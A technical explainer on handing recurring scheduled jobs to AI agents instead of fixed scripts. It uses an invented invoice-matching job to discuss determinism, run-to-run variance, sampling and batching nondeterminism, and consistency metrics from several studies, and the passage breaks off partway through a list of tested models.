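# Replacing scheduled scripts with AI agents for recurring tasks

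## What changes when an agent takes over a scheduled script?

A scheduled script is a program with fixed steps that a scheduler starts at set times. Businesses use such scripts for recurring work, such as nightly backups, weekly sales reports or checking invoices against orders. A scheduled agent does the same kind of work using a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with tools, which are functions that let it read files, query a database or send mail. A scheduler starts the agent at set times with a saved prompt that describes the job in ordinary language, and the model chooses its own steps on each run. A run is one execution of the job, from the scheduler's trigger to the end of the process.

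By late 2026 anyone with a free ChatGPT account could set up a simple scheduled agent. *Free accounts can now access ChatGPT's upgraded task scheduling tool* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the change in August. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, free accounts can have three active tasks, each running at most once a day, and the larger plans allow up to fifteen. Companies that host software have followed. In November, Railway's *Changelog #0317* (2026) announced a service that starts "a fresh cloud agent" at each scheduled time, and suggested jobs such as reviewing the night's production errors at 8 a.m. every weekday and grouping them by likely cause.

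### The script and its timer

Cron, the best-known scheduler, has belonged to Unix systems since the 1970s. It works from a table in which each line holds a time and a command:

```
0 2 * * *  /opt/jobs/match_invoices.py >> /var/log/match_invoices.log 2>&1
```

The five fields at the front stand for minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week, and an asterisk means "every". Cron starts the program `match_invoices.py` at 02:00 each day. The end of the line sends everything the program prints, including error messages, to a log file. The operating system runs the program as a process, a running copy with its own memory. When the process ends, it returns a number called the exit code. By convention, zero means success and any other number means failure. Cron doesn't act on this code, but many other schedulers display it as a green or red status.

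The log and the exit code help only if somebody checks them. *Day 28｜交給 Claude 每天自動跑，怎麼確認它真的做完？* (Marcus, 2026) describes a daily project check in which the Windows scheduler started Claude, Anthropic's model. From 11 July, the job ended with exit code 1 every morning for about three weeks. Windows PowerShell had misread the script file's encoding and garbled the Chinese prompt, so Claude received an effectively empty message. The log recorded every failure, but Marcus believed the check was in daily use and discovered the failures only when going back through the log.

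The program in the cron line above belongs to an invented company. Every night it reads the day's 200 supplier invoices, matches each one to a purchase order (the company's own record of what it ordered and at what price), posts the matches to the ledger and mails the exceptions to the accounts department. In outline:

```
invoices   = load_invoices(received = yesterday)     # about 200
orders     = load_open_purchase_orders()
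exceptions = []

for inv in invoices:
    po = orders.get(inv.po_number)
    if po is None:
        exceptions.add(inv, "no such order")
    elif inv.supplier_id != po.supplier_id:
        exceptions.add(inv, "wrong supplier")
    elif abs(inv.total - po.total) > 0.01 * po.total:
        exceptions.add(inv, "amount differs")
    else:
        post_to_ledger(inv, po)

send_mail("accounts@example.com", exceptions)
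exit(0)
```

The third test applies the company's tolerance of 1% of the order. An invoice for €1,012 against an order for €1,000 is €12 over, which exceeds the €10 limit, so it goes to the accounts department.

### What "deterministic" means

Programmers call a script like this deterministic. In its exact sense the word means that the same code, with the same inputs and in the same environment, gives the same output. Written as a function:

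output = f(code, inputs, environment)

The inputs include the invoices, the order table, the state of the ledger, the current time, any random numbers and any replies from other computers. The environment is the operating system, the programming language, the libraries (ready-made code that the script uses) and settings such as the time zone. If an engineer restores all of this to last Tuesday's state and reruns the job, the script will enter the same invoices in the ledger and mail the same ones.

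A deterministic script gives the same result only while its code, inputs and environment stay the same, and scripts often break when one of these changes. A supplier may start writing "PO-4471" instead of "4471", and from that night on the script flags all of its invoices as exceptions. A library update may change how the script reads the date 03/04. In central Europe and most of the United States, 02:00 does not exist on the night the clocks go forward, so what happens to a job scheduled for that time depends on the version of cron. The script is still deterministic in each case, and the main practical benefit is that an engineer can find the cause by restoring the old code, inputs and environment one at a time until the old result returns.

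### One run of a scheduled agent

Now the company hands the job to an agent. In place of the outline, somebody in the accounts department writes this:

> Every night, read the supplier invoices that came in the day before. Match each one to its purchase order, allowing for small differences in the amount. Post the matched invoices to the ledger. Email accounts@example.com a list of the ones you could not match, with the reason for each.

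A run then goes as follows.

1. At 02:00 the scheduler triggers the job, much as cron did.
2. The harness, which is the software around the model, opens a fresh session that contains nothing from the night before. It puts together one long text: a system prompt (standing instructions, in large part from the provider), a description of each tool, and the saved prompt.
3. The harness sends this text to the model. The model cannot touch the company's database itself. It answers with a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments, for example `list_invoices(date="2026-12-03")`. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the text.
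4. The harness sends the longer text back, and the model produces its next call. This loop may go round a few times or a few hundred times. The model may open the 200 invoices one by one, load them in batches, or write a small program that compares them all and then run it. Nothing in the prompt settles which.
5. Once the model answers with ordinary text and no tool call, the loop ends. That text is the final message. The harness stores it and the process exits, usually with code 0, which records that the process finished and leaves open whether the ledger is right.

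The tool calls, their arguments, their results and the final text together make up the trace, the agent's counterpart to a log.

The timer itself has hardly changed. Users of Anthropic's desktop app can still type a cron expression, such as `0 9 * * *` for nine each morning, and the app checks the schedule every minute. If the computer was asleep at the set time, the app starts one catch-up run when the computer wakes, so a job set for 9 a.m. may run at 11 p.m. Anthropic advises putting a guard in the prompt, such as an instruction to skip the review if it is after 5 p.m. A programmer would have written that guard in code, as a comparison of the clock with 17:00, but the agent's model has to read and apply the instruction afresh on each run.

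Some products also use earlier runs as input to later ones. OpenAI offers a type of recurring job that returns to the same conversation each time, and Microsoft advertises a memory that "captures patterns over time". Repeating a run of such a job also requires restoring the conversation or memory as it was when the run began.

### How current products set up the job

Anthropic launched scheduled jobs for Claude Code, its programming agent, as a research preview on 14 April 2026. *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) called them routines, but by November *Claude Code Docs* listed them as "scheduled tasks, formerly routines". OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has automations, which the company's late-2026 help pages still treat as separate from ChatGPT's scheduled tasks. GitHub, the largest host of software projects, released its Agentic Workflows as a public preview in June 2026, and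 its documentation warns that they may change. Microsoft includes scheduled tasks in Azure SRE Agent, which monitors systems in Microsoft's cloud. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.

OpenAI's *Automations* and the other companies' documentation give this picture of who settles what:

| Product | The user writes | Fixed before the run | Left to the model |
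|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code scheduled tasks | A prompt | Trigger, code repository and connected services; in the desktop version also folder and permission mode | Which files to read, which commands to run, what to change |
| Codex automations | A prompt, which may call a skill (a saved set of instructions) | Schedule, project and limits on access; the model too, if the user picks one | The steps, and whether there is anything to report |
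| GitHub Agentic Workflows | A text file with settings at the top and instructions below | Trigger, permissions, tools and permitted kinds of output | How to follow the instructions, and what the output contains |
| Azure SRE Agent | A description of the check | Schedule, number of runs and level of autonomy | The plan, the data to query, the findings and the recommended next steps |

GitHub specifies the most in advance. The settings in its sample file make the job run daily, give it read access to the project, and permit one kind of write, creating an issue (a post on the project's task list). A command then compiles the file into an ordinary workflow for GitHub Actions, the company's system for automated jobs. The instructions remain prose after this step. They include a request for a summary of the last 24 hours and the line "Adjust the level of detail based on how much activity occurred,"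 which the compilation does not convert into a number.

Microsoft's sample prompts look more like scripts. One asks for every application that has restarted in the last 24 hours, uses more than 80% of its memory or has an error rate above 1%, all of which a few lines of code could check. Code would have more trouble with the other work Microsoft describes, such as connecting yesterday's software release with today's errors. Microsoft says the process "isn't a cron job running a script", yet it also promises "consistent automated checks every time". That promise is plausible when the alternative is a team whose members each check by hand in their own way, but a company with a working script already has more consistent checks than such a team.

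A scheduled task may not even specify which model runs it. OpenAI lets users keep the default setting, and GitHub uses its own Copilot agent if the file doesn't specify another. In Anthropic's desktop app, an organisation can set a default model for all its users, but a catch-up run that begins as the app opens may use the account's own default instead. An on-time run and a late run of the same task can therefore use different models even if nobody has edited the task.

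The instructions can also change. The first sample automation in OpenAI's documentation reviews the past day's sessions and improves the user's skills where they caused problems. Any other automation that calls one of those skills will follow the new text on its next run. Anthropic is stricter. A task can rewrite its own prompt only during a run that the user starts manually, and the user must approve each change.

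The invoice job is office work rather than programming, so the nearest fit among these companies' products is Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for such work. According to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, the user fills in a name, a prompt, an approval mode and a frequency, and may add a model and a folder. The form has no field for a tolerance or a matching rule, so the user can only specify those in the prompt. If the user has told Cowork always to ask before it uses a certain tool, a scheduled run may wait for an answer or finish without that tool. If this happened with the ledger tool at 02:00, no invoices would be posted that night.

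eWeek's *Anthropic Debuts ‘Repeatable Routines’ in Major Claude Code Automation Update* places routines between traditional automation and full AI agents, and suggests that they avoid the unpredictability of agents that run for a long time. There is something in this. A session that ends after one job cannot carry a mistake into the next night by way of its own memory. But within the job the model still picks every step, and that is where the invoice agent departs from the script.

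### Three differences

The first difference is that an agent's runs can vary even when the prompt, data and model version are the same, which is called run-to-run variance. A language model builds its answer piece by piece and normally draws each piece at random from a set of likely ones. An early difference of a few words can therefore lead to a different tool call and then a different path. The script sends the invoice for €1,012 to the accounts department every time, while the agent may treat the €12 difference as small and post the invoice in one run, but list the invoice as an exception in another.

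An agent's behaviour can also drift, meaning that it changes lastingly even though the job's owner has edited nothing. A provider may put a newer model behind the same name, reword the system prompt or alter a tool. A library update can change a script's behaviour in a similar way, but the company can keep the old library on its own machine. It can't do that with the models behind these products, which run on someone else's machines.

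Finally, the agent has no fixed specification. The script's code fully defines the job, and anyone who can read code can find the 1% in it. The agent's prompt allows "small differences". Its owner could write 1% there too, and probably should, but other cases would still be undefined. Suppose a supplier delivers half of a €1,000 order and bills €500. The script treats the invoice as an exception because the amounts differ. The company might not want that result, but an accountant can find the rule in the code at any time and ask for a change. The prompt doesn't mention part deliveries, so the model decides how to handle the invoice during the run, some time after 02:00. The next morning, the accountant can check the trace to see what it decided that night.

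## Why put an agent on the schedule at all?

A company might still want an agent for cases like the half-delivered order, which the script can only report as "amount differs". An agent with access to the warehouse records could find the delivery note, work out that €500 is the right price for half the goods, and tell the accounts department. Supporters of scheduled agents also expect them to keep working when a new file format or a redesigned screen would break a script.

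### Chores without a rule

Most software projects already use continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds the program and runs its tests whenever a programmer submits a change. CI suits questions with a definite answer, such as whether a test passes. GitHub's *Continuous AI in practice* argues for using agents on chores that have no such answer, such as checking whether the documentation still matches the code. Suppose a function's description says it returns prices with tax, and a programmer changes the function to return them without tax. The program still runs, and no search for a fixed pattern will find the mismatch, because finding it requires understanding both the description and the code. An agent can read both, explain the difference and propose a correction.

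In one of GitHub's demonstrations, an agent installed the outside software a project depends on, read its help text and compared it with the text from previous days. It found and reported a new option that the documentation didn't mention. Ordinary CI could handle part of this task, although GitHub considers the task beyond it. A short script could save the help text every day and list the lines that differ. The model is useful for the next step, deciding whether a changed line matters to the project.

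Another agent wrote more than 1,400 tests in 45 days, and the share of the project's code that the tests run rose from about 5% to nearly 100%. The model use cost about $80, which is cheap for a chore that programmers often put off. However, a test can run a line of code without checking that the result is correct.

When GitHub announced Agentic Workflows, it wrote that they "do not replace build, test, or release pipelines", and it advises extending ordinary CI wherever a rule is enough. A release pipeline turns code into the program customers receive. Programmers can write down every step, and they want the same code to produce the same program each time. GitHub also requires a person to approve any code change an agent proposes, whereas the invoice agent posts to the ledger at night with nobody watching.

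The same announcement offers a looser rule of thumb, that repetitive work might suit an agent if people can describe it in words. This rule is too broad because it includes work that a simple script can do. The accounts department described the invoice job in four sentences, but a programmer had already written a script for it in about fifteen lines.

### When formats change

A supplier's switch from "4471" to "PO-4471" defeats the script, but a person would see at once that the two mean the same, and a language model probably would too. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested this kind of robustness in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two sets of tasks. GAIA consists of 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used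 26 airline tasks in which the agent looks up and changes bookings. They measured robustness as a ratio, capped at 1:

robustness = accuracy with the disturbance / accuracy without it

An agent that solves 80% of the tasks normally and 76% under disturbance scores 0.95.

For the format test on τ-bench, the researchers changed how the airline's tools returned data. The field `flight_number` became `flightNumber`, and 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. They also wrapped the whole reply in an extra layer and renamed the tools' parameters. A script that looks for `flight_number` would fail on the first change. Most models performed almost as well as before, with scores close to 1 on τ-bench and high on GAIA.

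The fault test produced similar scores, but it is weaker evidence for agents. A program between the agent and its tools selected 20% of the calls and simulated a failure, most often a timeout, a server error or a refusal because of too many requests. In the published pseudocode, this program then retries the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and finally 70% chance of success. The chance that a call fails all the way through is therefore

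0.20 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.021

so only about 2% of calls reach the agent as faults. A task with twenty calls would still have at least one fault about a third of the time, which gives the agent something to recover from. But a script with the same retry loop would get the same protection, and programmers have written such loops for decades.

Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that they left out restructured databases, new interface versions and documents with a changed layout. An accounts department would hope an agent could handle a redesigned invoice. The format changes the researchers did make kept the meaning of the data the same. An agent that copes with new field names may still compare the wrong amount if a supplier starts stating totals without tax.

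The models were more sensitive to changes in their instructions. For each task, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five versions that imitated hasty typing, with abbreviations, typos and unfinished sentences, but kept all the original information. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, while several dropped markedly on GAIA. The researchers suggest that the airline tools in τ-bench leave only a few valid ways to carry out a request, which limits the damage from a misreading. On an open question, a slightly different reading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and the error then grows.

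A scheduled agent runs the same saved prompt every night, so its sensitivity to wording matters mainly when someone edits the prompt. An accountant who tidies up the wording of the invoice prompt may accidentally change which invoices the agent posts. Results also varied between runs with identical wording.

### The same office task, done both ways

Offices have long automated clerical work with robotic process automation (RPA), software that clicks and types through other programs in fixed steps. RPA is known for breaking when a screen changes, so comparing it with an agent is a good test of what the agent adds.

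*Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025) compares UiPath, a commercial RPA product, with an Anthropic agent that operates a computer through its screen. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. One of the three tasks, which resembles the invoice job, was to open four invoice images in two different layouts and copy the number, date, company and total from each into a file.

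In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed script and an agent on a real job from a Brazilian breast clinic, fetching patients' scan reports from a laboratory's website. Each did the job once and again a week later. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, one of Google's small, cheap models.

| Task | Fixed automation | Agent |
|---|---|---|
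| Copy data from four invoices (Průcha and colleagues) | 10 of 10 runs succeeded; 20 seconds | 6 of 10 runs succeeded; 203 seconds |
| Watch a share price and report a fall (Průcha and colleagues) | 10 of 10; 54 seconds | 9 of 10; 110 seconds |
| Fill in a form whose layout keeps changing (Průcha and colleagues) | 10 of 10; 140 seconds | 0 of 1 |
| Fetch scan reports (Schulz and colleagues) | 142 of 142 wanted reports, 5 unwanted; 16 seconds per patient | 137 of 142 wanted reports, 11 unwanted; 207 seconds per patient |

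The fixed automation was faster on every task that both finished, and it made fewer errors. The difference in reliability on the invoice task could be chance, since each method had only ten runs. If both were equally reliable, a difference that large would occur about 9% of the time. The agent in the clinic also cost about six times as much per report, even though ordinary code did its filtering and downloading.

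The agent's clear advantage was its short setup time. Průcha and colleagues spent about 240 minutes building the invoice robot and about 15 minutes on the agent's prompt. An experienced developer would have built the robot faster, since roughly half of the 240 minutes went to learning to use text recognition and correcting a formatting mistake. The time saved can also be lost quickly. If four in ten nightly runs fail and each failure takes an employee ten minutes to deal with, that averages four minutes a night and uses up the 225 minutes saved in about 56 nights.

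On the changing form, the agent found the right fields each time the layout changed, but its software froze before it could finish. The UiPath robot completed all ten runs because the changing layout was part of the task, so the robot's developer could plan for it. An agent's flexibility is therefore most useful when nobody foresaw the change, and neither study tested that properly. The laboratory's website kept the same layout throughout.

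Neither team measured maintenance, although Schulz and colleagues mention it in their title. Agents may well save repair work, but these comparisons give no figure for it. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes than the two tested here. They are less certain to close the gap in speed, because an agent, unlike a script, has to wait for a model at every step.

### How well agents do recurring work now

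Late-2026 success rates for OpenAI's agents also fall well short of what people expect from a script. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research work without human help. One task is close to a scheduled job. The agents watch the training of a new model, which can take weeks, for signs of trouble. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), their estimated success rate at this was 79% between 1 August and 18 October. The estimated rate was 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

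A 79% success rate is useful if an engineer is nearby to handle the failures, but it would be poor for a job that runs unattended. If each night's run were independent, all five runs in a working week would succeed only about 31% of the time (0.79⁵). The 79% figure does not transfer directly to matching invoices, because that job is narrower and OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to hand over. But it suggests that current agents still need someone to check on them when the work involves spotting problems.

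### Jobs that need no judgement

If fixed rules can do the whole job, an agent adds cost and variance and gives nothing in return. MPT Solutions' *Stop Turning Your Cron Jobs Into Agents* is an engineer's account of more than thirty scheduled processes, only three of which use an agent. The engineer asks four questions before using one:

- Is it impossible to list the inputs in advance?
- Does the output require judgement?
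- Will a person review every run before it takes effect?
- Is a rare mistake cheap enough to accept?

This is one person's experience, but the reasoning also applies to the invoice job. If an agent misjudged 1% of the invoices, it would get two wrong every night, or about 730 a year, and the errors might have nothing in common. A mistake in the script's rules would affect every invoice of the same kind, which makes it easier to notice and to correct with a single change.

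Some companies that sell or develop agents give similar advice. UiPath, which now offers agents alongside its robots, recommends the robots for repetitive, structured work. *Script-Only Cron Jobs*, from Nous Research, describes a "no-agent mode" for the company's Hermes agent. In this mode, the scheduler runs a script without using a model and sends whatever the script prints to a chat service such as Telegram or Slack. It sends no message if the script prints nothing, and an error alert if the script ends with a non-zero exit code or takes too long.

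The user doesn't have to write the script. In the documentation's example, a user asks Hermes to check a computer's memory every five minutes and send a warning whenever it is more than 85% full. The agent writes a few lines of code and schedules them, and the check then runs 288 times a day without calling a model. Nous Research instructs the agent to run a script without the model whenever the script can fully determine the message, and to keep the model for work such as summarising a long document or picking interesting items from a news feed.

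### Sorting the steps of the invoice job

Most jobs mix rules and judgement, so it makes more sense to choose between code, a model and a person for each step than for the whole job. A workable test is to imagine two careful clerks applying the same written rule to the same data. If they would always give the same answer, the step belongs in code. If they might reasonably disagree, a model can do the step, provided that a person or program checks its answer before anything irreversible happens. Without such a check, a person should do the step.

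| Step | Could two careful clerks disagree? | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Load yesterday's invoices and the open orders | No | Script |
| Read the order number, supplier and total | No, if the invoice is a data file with named fields; sometimes, if it is a scan or a letter | Script; a model for documents the script can't read |
| Find the purchase order | No, if the number is there; yes, if it is missing or garbled | Script; a model suggests an order for the rest |
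| Check that the supplier is the same | No | Script |
| Compare the amounts, with a tolerance of 1% | No | Script |
| Explain an amount that differs | Yes | Model, with an accountant's approval |
| Post the matches to the ledger | No | Script |
| Write the reason for each exception | No for the three standard reasons; yes for anything unusual | Script; a model adds a note on unusual cases |
| Send the email | No | Script |

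Under this division, the company keeps its script and gives the model only the cases the script can't settle. If 185 of the 200 invoices pass every test, the model works on the other 15, without access to the ledger.

The division can also change over time, because some decisions that seem to need judgement follow a rule that nobody has written down yet. Once the accountants have approved a few part deliveries, they may agree that a bill is correct if it is within 1% of the price of the goods that arrived. If half of a €1,000 order arrived, a bill between €495 and €505 would be correct. A programmer can add this rule to the script in a few lines if the warehouse records deliveries in a form the script can read.

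## How much do two runs of the same job differ?

Two runs of a model are most likely to disagree on the 15 invoices that the script can't settle. One run may post the €1,012 invoice for the €1,000 order and the next may list it, even if both start from the same copy of the company's data. The difference can come from how the model picks its words, or from tiny rounding differences on the provider's computers. In daily use, runs also differ because the data that the tools read changes.

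### How a model picks its next word

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it calculates a score for every token it knows. The software around it turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the high scores:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, T is the temperature, and the sum in the denominator covers all tokens. Suppose only two tokens matter for the €1,012 invoice, "post" with a score of 2 and "list" with a score of 1.

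| Temperature | Chance of "post" | Chance of "list" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

At temperature 1, a common default, the agent would list the invoice in about one run in four. The formula divides by the temperature, so it can't be used at zero, and programmers treat that setting as an instruction to always take the highest-scoring token.

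A run contains thousands of token draws, and each one changes the text that later draws depend on. Even if the most likely token had a 99% chance at each of 100 points, the software would pick it all 100 times in only 37% of runs (0.99¹⁰⁰). Most departures from the most likely token are harmless, since "Next I will" and "I will now" can lead to the same tool call. The few that matter determine which tool the agent calls or whether it treats €12 as a small amount.

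Users often can't turn off random sampling. Rabanser and colleagues note that users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The form for a scheduled task in Claude Cowork has no temperature field either.

### Why temperature zero still varies

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test that gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The responses included 80 distinct versions, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

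The variation starts with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three digits:

(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000 + 4 = 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1000 + 8 = 1010

The computer rounds 1004 down to 1000 and 1008 up to 1010. Real models use more precise numbers, but the last digits still depend on the order.

The order of addition changes because a provider's server processes many customers' requests together, in a batch, on GPUs (chips that perform many calculations at once). The software splits up the work in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. If a request is alone in the batch, two parts of the chip add two numbers each, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests arrive together, one part of the chip adds all four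 of a request's numbers in turn, which gives ((a + b) + c) + d. The totals may differ in their last digits. When two tokens have almost the same score, that difference can change which one ranks first, and the model then continues from different text.

The invoice agent's behavior at 02:00 can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the provider's servers then. The chips themselves aren't random; Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. In the formula output = f(code, inputs, environment), the other customers' requests are part of the environment, but the company running the agent can't see or restore them.

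Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the number and version of the provider's GPUs can also change a model's output at temperature zero. Small rounding differences grow in reasoning models because their long chains of intermediate steps leave more text for an early difference to affect.

### What identical output costs

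Batch-invariant computation removes the effect of the other customers by always adding the numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. In the example with four numbers, the chip would always calculate (a + b) + (c + d), even when another order would be faster. With this method, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical texts from the Feynman prompt.

The batch-invariant method is slower. In the same researchers' test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally and 55 seconds with the method, or 42 seconds after they improved one part of it. Zhao and colleagues measured a larger slowdown. Producing one more token for each of 32 requests took 88.4 milliseconds instead of 19.4, and the number of tokens a server could produce per second fell by up to 74%.

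A provider can't easily limit the slowdown to the customers who want deterministic output. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test with eleven requests, only one of which needed it. The whole batch had to use the slower method, and total output fell by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why deterministic generation is mostly confined to debugging and verification.

Faster methods are appearing. Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, processes each prompt separately, then runs the fast calculations on batches of a fixed size, filling empty places with dummy requests. This cuts the step that took 88.4 milliseconds to 32.6. *MarginGate* (2026) describes a system that rechecks a token only when the leading scores are so close that rounding could change the choice.

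CoRun can also repeat the random draws at higher temperatures if each request includes a fixed seed, the number a computer uses to generate its random numbers. But the guarantee holds only for the same model, settings, hardware and software, so the output may change if a provider moves the model to newer chips.

An engineer could use such a service to repeat a failed run exactly and look for the cause. Identical output for identical input is less useful for the nightly job, because the input changes every night, with another 200 invoices and another date. A fully deterministic model might still treat similar invoices differently, for example by always posting one for €1,012 and always listing one for €1,011.

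A script's result can also change suddenly, since €1,010.00 passes the 1% test and €1,010.01 doesn't. But somebody chose that boundary, while the model's isn't written down and may shift with the supplier's name or the order of the invoices. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of elementary tasks for leading models, includes a score that requires a model to succeed both in repeated runs and on closely related variants of the same task, which is closer to what a nightly job needs.

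### When the data changes between runs

Even a repeatable model will act differently if its tools return something different. Suppose the server crashes at 02:20 and the scheduler restarts the job at 02:30. By then a supplier has sent a corrected invoice and the first run has posted 90 matches, so the second run reads a different set of invoices and a changed ledger. Strictly, the difference comes from changed data and isn't run-to-run variance, but the accounts department may not be able to tell the two apart.

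A script that restarts at 02:30 has the same problem. An agent adds to it by choosing what to read and when, so it may read the order table before a colleague's correction in one run and after it in the next. Rabanser and colleagues found that the number of steps and tool calls varied more on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, than in τ-bench's simulated airline office. They attribute this partly to changes in web content.

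### Four measures of consistency

One way to compare runs is to ask whether they all succeed. If a single run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance that all k runs succeed is

pass^k = p^k

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the k runs succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)^k. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, pass@5 is 99.999% and pass^5 is 59%. Pass@5 is useful to a programmer who can try five times and keep the best answer, but a company whose agent posts to the ledger every night needs all five runs in a working week to succeed, and pass^5 is the chance of that.

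*ORAgentBench* (2026) shows how much the two can differ in practice. It tests agents on operations research, the mathematics of planning things such as routes and production. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, running in Claude Code, attempted each task three times.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Solved at least once | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 18 | 7 |
| Medium | 41 | 18 | 6 |
| Hard | 34 | 11 | 1 |

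The agent solved about 40% of the easy tasks in an average run. If it had the same chance of solving each one, it would have solved about two of the 32 three times in a row (32 × 0.396³). It solved seven that consistently, so it can do some tasks fairly reliably and others hardly at all. A company can't tell from the average which kind of task its job is.

Outcome consistency, the measure that Rabanser and colleagues use, ignores whether the agent is right and asks only whether its results agree. A yes-or-no result with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

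consistency = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

Suppose the agent should list the €1,012 invoice and does so in four runs out of five. Then p is 0.8 and the score is 0.36. In the researchers' example, an airline's agent approves a refund for three out of five identical requests, which scores only 0.04. An agent that is always wrong scores 1, the same as one that is always right. With only five runs, scores also come out somewhat high, since a coin toss would score 0.2 on average.

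Neither measure looks at how the agent reached its result. Tool-sequence similarity compares the names of the tools that two runs called, in order. It counts the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn one sequence into the other, and divides by the length of the longer one:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer sequence

Suppose one run lists the invoices, opens an order, posts a match and sends the email. Another run does the same but also opens a delivery note before it posts the match. One insertion turns four steps into five, so the similarity is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. For more than two runs, the measure is the average similarity over all pairs. If a third run repeated the first exactly, the three runs would score (1 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.87.

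Argument consistency compares what the runs passed to their tools at each step. It divides the number of name-and-value pairs that two calls share by the number of different pairs in both calls together. For example:

```
run 1:  post_to_ledger(invoice="881", order="4471", amount=1012)
run 2:  post_to_ledger(invoice="881", order="4471", amount=1000)
```

The calls share two pairs, the invoice and the order. The two amounts count separately, which makes four distinct pairs in total, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5. The score would fall just as much if the calls agreed on the amount but wrote a date in two formats, which a ledger might treat as the same. The measure also compares steps by their position. In the example with the delivery note, one extra step means that every later call is compared with the wrong one, and those steps score zero even if the arguments are the same.

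Pass^k is hard to apply to recurring jobs that have no single right answer, such as summarising customer feedback. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) measures how much the meaning of these summaries varies from run to run. A simple version of this measure is to count the topics two runs share. If each run names five main complaints and three appear in both, the runs share three of seven distinct complaints, or 43%.

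### Same tools, different arguments

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had each of six models do 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1, producing 1,140 traces. The agents used ten simulated tools, including an address book, a calendar and a mailbox. To keep the data fixed, the tools always returned the same reply to the same call.

| Model | Tool-sequence similarity | Argument consistency | Different tool sequences in ten runs |
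|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 3.3 |

On average, tool-sequence similarity was 0.87 and argument consistency was 0.69. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, but the arguments they passed varied more. Fewer than 5% of the final messages matched word for word, even when the tool calls were the same, so a different final message doesn't mean the agent acted differently.

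Yagubyan then split the combinations of model and task into two halves by how similar their tool sequences were across runs. In the more consistent half, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in the other half. The consistency of the tools' arguments had no significant link with correctness, and Yagubyan calls variation in arguments benign.

That conclusion suits a mailbox search that ignores capital letters better than it suits a ledger, where a run can use the right tool and still post €1,000 instead of €1,012. The gap between 90.2% and 61.2% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because hard tasks can cause both errors and varying tool sequences. The marking scheme also required certain tools, so skipping one counted against a run on both measures. A company can use an unusual tool sequence as a reason to inspect a run, but a familiar sequence doesn't prove that the run was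 correct.

Runs differed more when the instructions were vague. Four of the tasks were deliberately open, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." Their argument consistency was 0.52, compared with 0.72 for the other tasks, and their tool-sequence similarity was 0.79, compared with 0.89. Yagubyan advises clarifying a task before switching to another model. However, the open tasks also differed from the clear ones in content, which may explain part of the gap. The advice still suits the invoice prompt, because "small differences" is vague.

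### Larger and newer models

Yagubyan's models date from 2024 and 2025. Rabanser and colleagues tested newer ones too, running each task five times. Their 15 models were:

- from OpenAI, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 in two settings, and GPT-5.5
- from Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash
- from Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7

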